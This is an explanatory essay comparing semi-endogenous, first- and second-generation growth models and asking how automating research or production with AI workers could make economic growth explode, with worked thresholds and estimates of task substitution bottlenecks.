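# Does the choice between growth models matter once AI workers can be produced by investment?

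## The competing growth models and why history does not decide between them

Growth theory studies why output per person rises over decades and centuries. In the United States, output per person has risen by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, which doubles living standards roughly every 35 years. Growth economists attribute most of that rise to new technology, broadly defined to include better seeds, software and ways of running a factory. They disagree about what keeps new technology coming. Some think a steady research effort is enough, while others think ideas get harder to find, so that steady growth requires an ever larger research workforce. The disagreement used to concern research subsidies and the far future. It has become more pressing because firms may soon be able to add AI workers by investing, as they do with machines, and forecasts of the effects start from one or another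 of these models.

### Output, inputs and ideas

The models share a production function, a rule that turns inputs into output. A common form is

Y = K^α (A L)^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labor and A is the level of technology. The exponent α measures how strongly output responds to capital. With α = 1/3, doubling capital alone raises output by 26 percent, while doubling capital and labor together doubles it.

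Capital is an accumulable input, meaning that people can increase its stock by investing output. Human labor is not, because saving more this year does not produce more adult workers next year. A country that saves more therefore gets more machines per worker, but each extra machine adds less output than the last, so the boost to growth wears off. In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (1995) estimated from postwar data on advanced economies that a permanent rise in the investment rate lifts growth for eight to ten years at most.

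Technology is not subject to this limit because any number of people can use the same idea at once. In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1990) gives the example of a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a disk drive. To double its output of drives, the firm needs a second factory and workforce, but not a second design. If it had also spent twice as many hours on the design and produced a drive with 50% more storage, its total output of storage would have tripled. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, however many people share it, and in the long run output per worker grows at the same rate as A.

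That leaves the question of what makes A grow. The models answer it with an idea production function:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

The left side is the technology added per year. R is research effort, which one can think of as the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that measures how productive they are. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of technology, δ R^λ / A^β, which shows the effects of λ and β most clearly.

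The duplication exponent, λ, measures how much research speeds up when more people do it at the same time. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast. With λ = 0.5, they are only 41 percent faster, because some of them pursue the same discoveries. The other exponent, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. With β = 1, the same researchers produce half the percentage growth once technology has doubled. With β = 3, they produce an eighth, and with β = 0, they sustain the old growth rate indefinitely. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, the percentage by which a sustained 1 percent rise in research effort eventually raises technology. If λ = 1 and β = 2, the return is one half.

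### Three families

The oldest family of growth models has no idea production function. In Robert Solow's 1956 model, technology grows at a rate set outside the model, say 2 percent a year. Economists still use it to study saving or taxes when they don't need to explain technology. It is little help in predicting how a million extra researchers would affect technology, because in the model they have no effect on it.

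A semi-endogenous model has β above 0. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, built the standard version by modifying Romer's. For the growth rate δ R^λ / A^β to stay constant, the top of the fraction has to grow as fast as the bottom, and this fixes the long-run result:

growth of technology = (λ/β) × growth of research effort

The model is called "semi-endogenous" because growth comes from deliberate research, but its long-run rate depends on how fast the research workforce grows, and ultimately on population growth, which the simple model takes as given. A subsidy that moves people from factories to laboratories speeds up growth only for a while, though it leaves the country permanently richer than it would have been.

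In a fully endogenous model, a constant research effort, or a constant share of resources spent on research, sustains growth indefinitely. The first generation of these models, of which Romer's is the best known, sets β = 0. The growth rate of technology is then δ R^λ, so when λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate. Romer wrote that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model", and that theory could not settle whether research opportunities were petering out, though he saw no sign of this in recent history. He also held the population constant, so he did not have to consider what his equation implies when the number of researchers rises every year.

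It implies accelerating growth, that is, growth whose percentage rate itself rises over time. (Jones calls this case explosive. In the stricter sense, explosive growth is acceleration that would reach infinity at a finite date if the equations held, and a steadily growing research workforce with β = 0 does not go that far.)

The second generation appeared in the late 1990s, in papers by Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto, Peter Howitt and others who wanted to keep Romer's main result and lose the acceleration. They spread research over many product lines. Within each line β is still 0, but a larger economy has more lines, so a growing research workforce gets divided among a growing number of problems. A thousand more people working on batteries do nothing for shampoo. Growth then depends on researchers per product line, and if the number of lines keeps pace with the population, that comes down to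 the share of the population doing research. Herzer (2020), in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, writes one equation that covers all the research-based models. In a simplified form, with Q for the number of product lines, it reads

dA/dt = δ (R/Q)^λ A^(1−β)

If Q is constant, β = 0 gives Romer's model and β > 0 gives Jones's. If Q grows with the economy and β = 0, the result is the second-generation models.

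### Jones's objection to the first generation

If more researchers meant faster growth, growth should have accelerated throughout the twentieth century, but it did not. Jones counted fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers doing research and development in the United States in 1950 and almost a million by the late 1980s. In Japan the number rose from about 120,000 to over 400,000 in just over two decades. With λ = 1 and β = 0, the fivefold increase in the United States should have raised growth from 2 percent to 10 percent.

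American income per person grew by 1.81 percent a year from 1880 to 1929 and by 1.75 percent a year from 1929 to 1987. A straight line fitted to the logged data up to 1929 and extended to 1987 would have missed the 1987 level by about 5 percent. Productivity growth, which is closer to what the equation describes, showed no clear trend in the United States or Germany after World War II and fell in France and Japan.

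Three objections to this argument do little to weaken it. A smaller λ reduces the mismatch without removing it, because with λ = 0.5 a fivefold rise in researchers still raises growth from 2 percent to about 4.5 percent. A single country may be the wrong unit, since ideas cross borders, but research effort rose steeply in all four countries Jones examined, and adding them together does not change the result. The growth estimates are also imprecise. The 95 percent interval for the change in average growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 runs from a fall of 1.7 percentage points to a rise of 1.9, but even a rise of 1.9 points would only double the growth rate.

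Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, pointed out that growth rates have trended upward over a longer stretch of history, and that the stable postwar decades could reflect temporary factors or trouble in measuring technology. So β = 0 remains logically possible, but the first-generation models fail to explain the century for which good data exist.

### How two rival models both give 2 percent

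The semi-endogenous and second-generation models both survive Jones's objection, but for different reasons. Suppose research effort grows by 4 percent a year, close to the US rate after 1950, and so doubles about every 18 years. Take λ = 1 throughout, and β = 2 for the semi-endogenous model.

| | Start | After 18 years | After 36 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
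| Growth with β = 0 and no new product lines (first generation) | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| Level of technology in the two models below | 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Growth with β = 2 (semi-endogenous) | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Product lines (second generation) | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Researchers per product line | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Growth with β = 0 in each line (second generation) | 2% | 2% | 2% |

In the semi-endogenous row, four times as many researchers face problems that are four times as hard, because technology has doubled and difficulty rises with its square. In the second-generation row, research has not become harder. Each product line still has 100 researchers and improves by 2 percent a year. Someone who sees only the total number of researchers and the growth rate cannot tell which of the two economies this is.

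Economists call this observational equivalence, meaning that two models fit the available data equally well but make different predictions under other conditions. If the numbers of researchers and product lines stopped changing at the end of the table, the second-generation economy would keep growing at 2 percent indefinitely, while growth in the semi-endogenous economy would fall to 1 percent after 25 years and half a percent after 75. If the number of researchers instead doubled overnight and product lines stayed on their old path, growth would jump to 4 percent in both models. It would stay there in the second-generation model but fall halfway back to 2 percent within about ten years in the semi-endogenous one.

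The historical record is less clear-cut than the table, which makes the two models harder to separate. Jones (2002) notes that the share of American workers doing research tripled between 1950 and 1993, to more than 0.75 percent. Taken at face value, this counts against the second-generation model, because a tripled share should have meant more researchers per product line and faster growth. A defender can reply that the number of product lines follows total output, which grew by about 3 percent a year, much faster than the population. A defender can also question the count, because official statistics leave out much research, such as the work of starting a new kind of firm. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, grants that the research share, correctly measured, might not be rising at all.

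The same paper breaks the 2 percent down by source. Rising education accounts for about 0.5 points, more people in paid work for 0.2, and a better match of people to jobs (as discrimination declined) for perhaps 0.3. The remaining 1 point comes from new ideas. Jones assumes a return to research of one third and obtains that point from research effort growing at 3 percent a year, of which 1 point is growth in the workforce and 2 points are the rising share of it doing research. But a return of 1, with effort growing at only 1 percent and no rise in the share, gives the same result. Jones himself says that there are two unknowns and only one number to determine them.

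The models' forecasts differ widely. The research share and years of schooling cannot rise forever, and once they level off, growth in income per person falls to 0.3 percent a year on Jones's preferred numbers. In a second-generation model with a stable research share, the full percentage point of annual growth from ideas continues.

Whether a longer record could decide between the models depends on β, which is what we would use the record to estimate. Jones calculates how long a semi-endogenous economy takes to return halfway to a long-run growth rate of 1 percent after its growth rate has been pushed up to 2 percent. It takes 14 years with β = 3 and 203 years with β = 0.2. If β is low, a semi-endogenous economy would therefore look fully endogenous in a century of data.

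Small departures from the assumptions of second-generation models are also hard to detect in the data. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, showed that these models need the number of product lines to grow exactly in proportion to the population. If it grows more slowly, the acceleration returns; if it grows faster, research is spread more and more thinly and long-run growth again depends on population growth. This is a fair criticism of the theory, since nobody has given a good reason for exact proportionality, but it is less useful for interpreting the data. If lines grew with the population raised to the power 0.9, a fourfold rise in population would take growth from 2 percent to about 2.3 percent, a change too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations over a century. Economists have run statistical tests between the families of models, with conflicting results.

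### When population grew with output

For most of human history growth sped up, and Kremer explains this with a feedback between technology and population. In a world of farmers living near subsistence, better technology raises income per person only temporarily, because the population grows until income falls back to where it was. Ashraf and Galor (2011) support this part of the explanation, finding that before 1500 better technology had no significant effect on income per person. A larger population also has more potential inventors, who improve technology faster, which lets the population grow further. In Kremer's simplest version the growth rate of population is proportional to population itself, and the figures fit that surprisingly well. Around 10,000 B.C. there were about 4 million people, growing by less than a hundredth of a percent a year. In the year 1 there were 170 million, growing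 by 0.06 percent a year; in 1800 there were 900 million, growing by 0.6 percent; and in 1960 there were 3 billion, growing by 2 percent. The early numbers are educated guesses from archaeology and anthropology, but nobody doubts that population growth sped up.

The feedback stopped because technology kept accelerating, while there is a limit to how fast people can have children. Once technology began to grow faster than population, income per person rose. In what is called the demographic transition, people above a certain income have fewer children as they get richer, partly because their time becomes more valuable and partly because they spend more on educating each child. World population growth peaked in the 1960s and has fallen since, and Jones puts fertility in high-income countries at 1.7 births per woman, too few to keep a population constant without immigration. As a result, extra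 output no longer led to a larger population and therefore more researchers.

This long record does not decide between the models any more than the twentieth century does. Kremer's simple version has β = 0, but he shows that growth still accelerates when β is above 0. Population growth is then proportional to population raised to the power λ − β × (land's share of output), so it accelerates as long as the return to research, λ/β, exceeds land's share of output. With λ = 1, β = 1 and a land share of one tenth, the power is 0.9, and a tenfold larger population grows about eight times as fast, instead of ten times as fast as it would with β = 0. Prehistoric population estimates are too imprecise to distinguish the two.

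Ideas that get harder to find do not rule out accelerating growth unless the research workforce grows independently of output, as it has since the demographic transition. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) explains that even if technology contributes to its own growth with diminishing returns, growth can accelerate when labor also grows with technology and the combined effect is strong enough. Higher output used to increase labor by raising births, until rising incomes broke that link. AI workers would create a new link between output and labor, because firms could use output to build them, as they do with machines.

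## The case that the choice still matters when AI automates research but not production

Whether growth accelerates depends on which jobs the AI workers can do. If they can do every job, the economy can grow by copying workers, and growth accelerates whether or not ideas get harder to find. If they can do only research, people still have to make everything else, and output per person rises only as fast as technology improves. The forecast then depends on how much a larger research effort improves technology, which is where the rival growth models differ.

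AI companies may well automate research first. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that AI systems at Anthropic did 1 percent of research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26 percent in August. They expect AI to take over AI research before most other work because it happens on computers, has many clear measures of success, and is the work AI companies know best. Robots that could replace builders and factory workers are improving more slowly.

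### Automating production

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a literature review that they last revised in September 2025, treat the two kinds of automation separately and reach different verdicts on them. In the usual production function, extra machines add less and less because there are too few workers to run them. If machines can do the workers' jobs as well, that shortage disappears, and output becomes roughly

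Y = A K

where A now measures how many new machines one machine can build in a year. Suppose A is 1 and the economy invests a fifth of its output. The stock of machines then grows by 20 percent a year, leaving aside wear and tear, and so does output. If technology also improves by 2 percent a year, the growth rate itself climbs by 2 percent a year and reaches 40 percent after 35 years.

In both families of models, growth jumps and then accelerates without any AI doing research. In a second-generation model, a constant research effort supplies the 2 percent indefinitely. In a semi-endogenous model with a constant number of human researchers, technology improves more and more slowly but never stops, so the growth rate keeps climbing, but less quickly. A fixed supply of natural resources could change this. Resources now earn less than 5 percent of income. Trammell and Korinek calculate that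 if the resource share stayed at 5 percent, the economy would settle into steady growth more than ten times as fast as before instead of accelerating. If machines and technology were worse substitutes for natural resources, scarcity would eventually hold output back and growth could slow, though Trammell and Korinek think this limit is unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future.

### Automating research while ideas get harder to find

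Now suppose that AI can do research but people still have to produce the goods. Output is then roughly proportional to A L, technology times the human workforce. Machines do the research, and because people build them with a share of output, their number grows in line with output. Research effort R is therefore proportional to A L as well. Putting this into the idea production function gives (with ∝ for "is proportional to")

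growth of technology ∝ (A L)^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β) L^λ

Better technology now speeds up its own growth because it funds more AI researchers, and slows it because the remaining problems are harder. If λ is greater than β, so that the return to research is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems, and growth is explosive even though production still needs people. If the return is below 1, the feedback fades.

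Trammell and Korinek take a return of about one third from a study of the American economy by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. If a lucky discovery raises technology by 9 percent, output and the number of AI researchers also rise by 9 percent. The extra research eventually raises technology by another 3 percent, which pays for more researchers, who add another 1 percent, and so on, for a total of 13.5 percent. With a return of 1.2, the successive gains would be 9, 10.8 and 13 percent, and they would keep growing.

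With a return of one third, long-run growth still depends on population growth. Automating research raises the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, technology grows by 0.5 percent a year instead of 0.33. In Romer's model, where β is 0, the same automation produces a singularity, a date at which output in the equations becomes infinite, for any λ above 0.

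The extra sixth of a point is a long-run figure, though, and the years before then could look very different. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software matched the human brain in ability and efficiency, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years, and five more years at that pace would bring it to 640 million. If all of them did research, total research effort would rise more than thirtyfold. With a return of one third, that would eventually triple the level of technology, so the boost to growth could be very large even if it fades.

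### Whether AI researchers would face the same returns

The estimate of one third is based on human researchers, and Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why AI researchers might do better. People have separate brains that communicate slowly, whereas a laboratory can put extra computing power into one larger system, which might raise λ. Ideas may also get harder to find partly because nobody can keep enough earlier ideas in mind to combine them. A large AI system might be able to, which would lower β.

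As the research workforce has grown, it has drawn in less able researchers, but an AI company can run as many copies of its best system as it likes. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu correct for the decline in average ability and estimate the return at about three fifths. This is nearly double the usual estimate but still well below 1, so copying the best researcher would not be enough by itself.

One counterargument is that technology also improves through use, as engineers learn from running factories and doctors from treating patients. If research needs this information, a company with millions of brilliant AI researchers would eventually run short of it, and progress would again depend on the growth of the whole economy. Trammell and Korinek note that recent AI systems owe much to data people had already put on the internet. This objection applies mainly to explosions that start inside AI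 companies, where computing power can grow much faster than output.

### Fully endogenous models that do not explode

When AI automates research, growth explodes in Romer's model but need not in the second-generation models. Whatever kept growth steady as the number of human researchers rose might also keep it steady as the number of AI researchers rises.

Research may have a maximum speed, however many people do it. In Trammell and Korinek's simplified version of Alwyn Young's 1998 model, growth rises with the number of researchers but approaches a ceiling. Adding AI researchers would bring growth closer to that ceiling but wouldn't raise it, unless better technology also let them run experiments faster. A similar limit could apply to AI systems that improve themselves. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that forecasters can usually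 infer from past growth rates whether such a process would explode, but that a limit on parallel research adds another unknown.

Firms might also lose the incentive to innovate. A firm that invents a better process profits from it only until a rival invents a better one. If innovations came faster and faster, that period would shrink toward zero and nobody would pay for the research. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019) constructed a case in which partly automating research slows growth. Innovation in their example takes two stages, and AI speeds up only one. Investors in the other stage lose their monopoly sooner, so they invest less.

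The usual second-generation explanation for why growth hasn't accelerated is that a larger research workforce gets divided among more product lines, as in the batteries and shampoo example. Philip Trammell argues against this in *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026). If growing variety has prevented acceleration, then restricting variety would have caused it. Under standard assumptions, permanently cutting the number of products to early modern levels would be worth as much as a hundredfold rise in output. It is hard to believe that every country has passed up a gain that large.

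In *Second wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell works out what would follow if these models were nonetheless right. AI researchers who coordinated on a narrow range of products could then produce extremely fast growth, even if there were no more of them than there were human researchers a few generations ago and they could not build anything. Trammell finds this much less plausible than a ceiling on the speed of research. His best guess is that rising difficulty explains most, but not all, of the fall in progress per researcher.

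The forecasts, which mostly follow Trammell and Korinek, compare as follows.

| Model | AI automates research only | AI automates production as well |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-endogenous, return to research below 1 | Temporary boost, then slightly faster steady growth | Explosive |
| Semi-endogenous, return to research above 1 | Explosive | Explosive |
| First generation (β = 0) | Explosive | Explosive |
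| Second generation, ceiling on the speed of research | Steady growth, closer to the ceiling | Accelerating |
| Second generation, innovation limited by profits | Unclear, possibly slower | Accelerating |

Growth accelerates in every row of the right-hand column. When AI automates only research, the outcomes range from a slowdown to an explosion.

### Three kinds of research that feed one another

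The discussion so far has assumed one kind of research with one β. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. Software research makes AI programs more efficient, hardware research makes chips more powerful for their price, and general research improves everything else. The distinction is important because better software and chips increase the AI workforce directly, without first raising output. Ideas also seem to get harder to find much faster in some fields than in others.

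The size of the AI workforce in this model depends on how many chips the economy buys, how powerful they are and how efficiently the software uses them. AI does a fraction f of the tasks that people used to do in each sector: f_Y in production, f_S in software research, f_H in hardware research and f_A in general research. Growth is explosive if

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

Each β is the difficulty of ideas in its own sector, with λ set to 1. Labor's share of income, 1−α, is about 0.6. To see where the four terms come from, suppose the AI workforce grows by 1 percent.

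- In production, AI workers do f_Y of the tasks, so output eventually rises by f_Y percent, and the economy can buy that many more chips.
- In software research, effort rises by f_S percent, which makes software f_S/β_S percent more efficient. The same chips can then run that many more AI workers.
- In hardware research, chips become f_H/β_H percent more powerful for the same money, with the same effect.
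- In general research, technology improves by f_A/β_A percent. This makes both workers and machines more productive, and the economy invests part of the extra output in still more machines. Output therefore rises by more than technology does, by a factor of 1/(1−α), or about 1.67.

If these four effects add up to more than 1 percent, each increase produces a larger one. If they add up to less, the increases shrink, as in the example of the lucky discovery.

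Aghion, Jones and Jones published a proof in 2019 for the part of the condition that runs through output alone, without the software and hardware terms. Trammell found and corrected an error in it. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, 2026) gives a shorter proof, which ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced when Jones gave it the problem. The shorter proof also accounts for machines wearing out. Wear removes a fixed percentage of the machines each year, while the percentage that the feedback adds keeps rising, so wear can delay the explosion but not prevent it.

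### How much automation is enough

Davidson and colleagues use historical estimates to set β at about 1 in software research, 0.2 in hardware research and 3.1 in general research. With a labor share of 0.6, automating a tenth of the tasks in each sector adds the following amounts to the sum.

| Sector | β | Contribution of automating 10% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Production | none | 0.10 |
| Software research | 1 | 0.10 |
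| Hardware research | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| General research | 3.1 | 0.05 |

Together these come to 0.75. The sum passes 1, which removes any limit on growth, when AI does 13 percent of the tasks in all four sectors, 17 percent of those in software and hardware research, or 20 percent of those in hardware research alone. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by the same four economists about the paper, adds that automating 8 percent of tasks everywhere would double the growth rate of output.

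These thresholds are low mainly because β for hardware research (β_H) is only 0.2. If it were 1, the threshold for automation everywhere would rise from 13 percent to 28 percent, and the threshold for software and hardware research together would rise from 17 percent to 50 percent. Even full automation of hardware research alone would only just reach the threshold. The 0.2 figure reflects chips having improved about five times as fast as the industry's research workforce has grown. Trammell and Korinek point out that this interpretation assumes chip research gained nothing from advances in other industries. If it did gain, chip researchers were responsible for less of the improvement, and β_H is higher.

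β_A, the economy-wide β that growth theorists have traditionally argued about, has less influence here. No matter how far β_A rises above 3.1, the threshold for automation everywhere never exceeds about 14 percent, and lowering β_A to 0.2 reduces the threshold to between 6 and 7 percent. So when AI automates a little of everything, the choice between growth models can make an explosion easier to reach, but rising difficulty in general research can make it only slightly harder.

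### Where the choice of model decides the forecast

The result is quite different when AI completely automates one sector and people still do the work in others. The table below gives the sum for three values of β_A, again with a labor share of 0.6. In all three cases, people do the software and hardware research.

| What AI automates | β_A = 10 | β_A = 3.1 | β_A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All production, 5% of general research | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.08 |
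| All general research, no production | 0.17 | 0.54 | 1.67 |
| All general research, half of production | 0.67 | 1.04 | 2.17 |

When AI does all the work in production, the first term is 1. Any automated research then raises the sum above 1, however quickly ideas get harder to find. Someone who expects AI to automate both sectors can therefore ignore the dispute about β, at least when asking whether growth would explode.

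When AI does all the general research and none of the production, whether the choice between growth models matters depends on β_A. When β_A is 3.1, the sum is 0.54, and growth settles back down after a boost. As β_A approaches 0, the sum rises without limit.

However, whether automating research makes growth explode depends more on the size of β_A than on whether the model is semi-endogenous. The dividing line is at β_A = 1.67, while the semi-endogenous family begins at 0. An economy with β_A = 1 would need a growing research workforce over a century or two, like any other semi-endogenous economy, yet automating its research would make growth explode.

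Economists cannot yet determine the size of β from the historical record, because the growth that Jones attributes to new ideas fits a return to research of one third as well as a return of 1. When AI automates only general research, a return of one third keeps the sum well below 1, while a return of 1 brings it to the threshold or beyond. The two values therefore give opposite forecasts for an economy with AI researchers and human factory workers.

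In the last row of the table, where β_A = 3.1, AI that does all general research would also have to do about 46 percent of production tasks before growth became explosive. People who disagree about β can therefore agree on the outcome well before production is fully automated, unless they think β_A is much higher than 3.1.

### The six-year simulation

Chan and colleagues focus on a narrower case, in which AI companies automate software research with a roughly constant stock of chips. Better AI systems do better research, which produces better AI systems, and nothing else in the economy has to change. Only the term f_S/β_S remains. If AI does all the software research, growth is explosive when β_S is below 1 (more generally, when the return to research is above 1). With β_S at about 1, software research is almost exactly at the threshold, so even a small contribution from elsewhere can make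 growth explosive.

This helps explain Davidson and colleagues' most striking result. In a simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, they automate all of software research and 5 percent of the tasks in every other sector, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. With their values for β, the sum is 1.33, of which software research contributes 1, hardware research 0.25, production 0.05 and general research 0.03.

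The simulation starts from trends that are very fast by the standards of the wider economy. In their column, the economists cite estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and that the computing power needed to train a model of given ability has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. They warn that an economy only slightly above the threshold might take many decades to explode. They call the six-year figure an illustrative, back-of-the-envelope calculation.

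The result is also sensitive to its assumptions. If β_S were 1.5 instead of 1, the sum would be 0.99 and growth would not explode. If β_H were 1 and β_S stayed at 1, the sum would be 1.13, still explosive but much closer to the threshold. The simulation also assumes that tasks only people can do never become a bottleneck (an extension in the paper drops this assumption). And it takes the complete automation of software research as given, although in August 2026 AI was doing about a quarter of the research and development work at Anthropic without close supervision. The six years therefore show how short the interval could be under favorable conditions, but they are weak evidence about when, or whether, it will begin.

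### How long research could be the only automated sector

One reply is that an economy with automated research and human production would not last. Trammell and Korinek point out that machines able to do every production task are possible in principle, and that faster research would bring them sooner. A boost that would have faded could then become permanent, because AI researchers would have invented robots to automate production. On this view, the choice of growth model affects how the economy develops more than where it ends up.

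This is a good reply, but the choice of model would still affect how long the route takes. Suppose such robots require technology twice as advanced as today's, technology now improves by 1 percent a year, and AI raises research effort thirtyfold and holds it there. With λ = 1, technology doubles in a little over two years if β is 0, in just over three years if β is 1, and in about eight years if β is 3.1.

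## The case that bottlenecks matter more than the choice of growth model

Davidson and colleagues put the threshold for explosive growth as low as automating 13 percent of the tasks in every sector. They assume that plenty of work on some tasks can make up for a shortage of work on others, which many economists doubt. A hospital short of nurses could not treat many more patients even with unlimited free software. If most of the economy is like this, growth depends more on which jobs AI still cannot do than on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

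### How the scarcest task limits output

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. Suppose a company's output depends equally on design and assembly, and AI makes it ten times as productive at design. If σ is 1, total output rises 3.2-fold, and further improvements in design could raise it without limit. If σ is 0.5, output rises 1.8-fold and can never more than double, however much design improves, because the products still have to be assembled. If σ is close to 0, output hardly rises, because extra design is nearly useless without more assembly, like left shoes without right ones.

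Economists call tasks with σ below 1 weak links. The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of economic development, named after the rubber seals that turned brittle in the cold and caused the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

Bottlenecks also arise within jobs, because jobs combine many tasks. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) points out that there are now more radiologists, and that they earn more, because they do more than read scans. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb 2026) shows that automating part of a job can raise a worker's income by making the remaining tasks more valuable. Measures that average AI's abilities over all the tasks in a job therefore overstate how many workers it will displace.

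Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, built weak links into a model of the whole economy. People make each good until firms automate it, and then machines make it. Automation raises the share of income that goes to the owners of machines, because machines do more of the work. But as machines multiply, the goods they make get cheaper, and since those goods are poor replacements for what people make, customers spend a smaller share of their income on them, which lowers the owners' share. Farming's share of the economy shrank in this way as farming became far more productive. William Baumol described the general pattern in 1967, and economists call it Baumol's cost disease.

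In one of their examples, firms automate a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The share of tasks that people do falls toward zero without ever reaching it, yet growth stays steady and workers go on earning about two thirds of all income. The growth comes from concentrating people on fewer tasks. If a hundred workers cover ten tasks and machines take over five, each of the other five gets twenty workers instead of ten. Leaving aside other sources of progress, output in the long run grows at

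(fraction of human tasks automated per year) / (1 − σ)

If σ is 0.3 and an economy automates 2 percent of its remaining tasks each year, it grows at 2.9 percent a year. It can therefore automate continuously for a century without growing any faster, which is roughly what the United States has done.

Growth can still explode in this framework if AI takes over both production and research completely. But if people keep some essential research tasks, the cost disease can prevent the explosion, because their work then limits the pace of discovery. Aghion and colleagues wrote that economists did not know enough about how automation proceeds to say whether it would outpace the cost disease.

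### What infinitely good machines would be worth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to put numbers on the race. They begin with an extreme case in which AI becomes infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. Call the amount of work done on those tasks X and the work done on all other tasks Z. When σ is below 1, output Y satisfies

Y^(−(1−σ)/σ) = a X^(−(1−σ)/σ) + b Z^(−(1−σ)/σ)

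where a and b reflect how important the two groups are. In a competitive economy, the first term on the right makes up the same share of the total as the first group of tasks does of GDP. Call this share s. If X becomes infinite, its term disappears, because the exponent is negative. The right side falls to 1 − s of its old value, and solving for Y gives

new output / old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

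Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP, so s is 0.02. For cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer, Jones and Tonetti take half of what the economy pays for labor, or a third of GDP. The formula gives these gains in output:

| σ | Infinitely good software (2% of GDP) | Infinitely good cognitive work (33% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
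| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3 and report an 18 percent gain from cognitive work. Jones later repeated the exercise for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he assumed that cognitive labor accounts for half of all inputs and still found a gain of only 19 percent. The formula gives this figure when σ is 0.2.

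The answer depends on σ. Studies of how easily machines replace workers mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7, which is one reason to choose a low value. σ itself should be lower than these estimates, because they include firms' ability to move whole tasks from people to machines. Computers provide more direct evidence. A chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of business income fell from around 4.3 percent at the end of the 1990s to 3 percent recently. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought so much of it that its share rose. This is good evidence about the computing firms have had until now, which could take over only certain tasks, but weaker evidence about systems that could do almost anything a person does.

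The formula also assumes that workers stay in their current jobs. If AI did all the cognitive work, office workers could move to the tasks that machines still couldn't do, which would ease the bottleneck there. If they all moved and were as productive as the people already doing those jobs, the same equation with σ at 0.3 would give a gain of 48 percent instead of 19, even without any extra machines. Retraining takes time, so the 19 percent figure is a better guide to the first few years than to the decades after.

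A small gain in GDP can also accompany large gains in particular areas. Coey (2025), in *Beware arguments from cost disease*, argues that AI could transform broad sectors and greatly raise living standards while total growth stagnates, and that it is more useful to ask how much productivity will rise in each sector. Conversable Economist gives the example of medical research that adds decades of healthy life. These points about welfare are reasonable, but they don't change the growth forecast.

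### Past growth as a record of automation

Jones and Tonetti next estimate how much of past growth came from automation. They use growth in total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth left after accounting for increases in capital and labor. It averaged 1.2 percent a year in American private business from 1950 to 2023.

In their framework, firms give each task to a machine or a person, whichever is cheaper. At the moment a firm switches, the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, as machines go on improving at the task while people hardly improve at all. This splits productivity growth into two parts:

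productivity growth = baseline + (capital's share of income) × (how much faster machines improve than people)

The baseline combines people's own improvement at their tasks with every other source of progress. To measure it, Jones and Tonetti start from the growth of effective labor per worker, which is 2.3 percent a year in official statistics after adjusting for changes in labor's share of income. Automation raises effective labor per worker by concentrating people on fewer tasks. With σ at 0.3, automating 1 percent of the remaining human tasks raises it by 1.43 percent. Jones and Tonetti estimate that firms automated 1.7 percent of those tasks a year, which accounts for growth of 2.4 percent a year, slightly more than the 2.3 percent total.

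That leaves a baseline of −0.1 percent. Machines must then have improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people to produce the observed 1.2 percent. The result is less strange than it sounds, because the statistics already exclude the effects of better education. Jones and Tonetti say that a graduate without a computer is probably not much better at inverting matrices today than in 1950.

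They also estimate that at least 87 percent of productivity growth would have disappeared if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, even with machines still improving at the tasks they already did. Those tasks would have made up a shrinking share of the economy's value, and the tasks left to people would have held back the rest of the economy.

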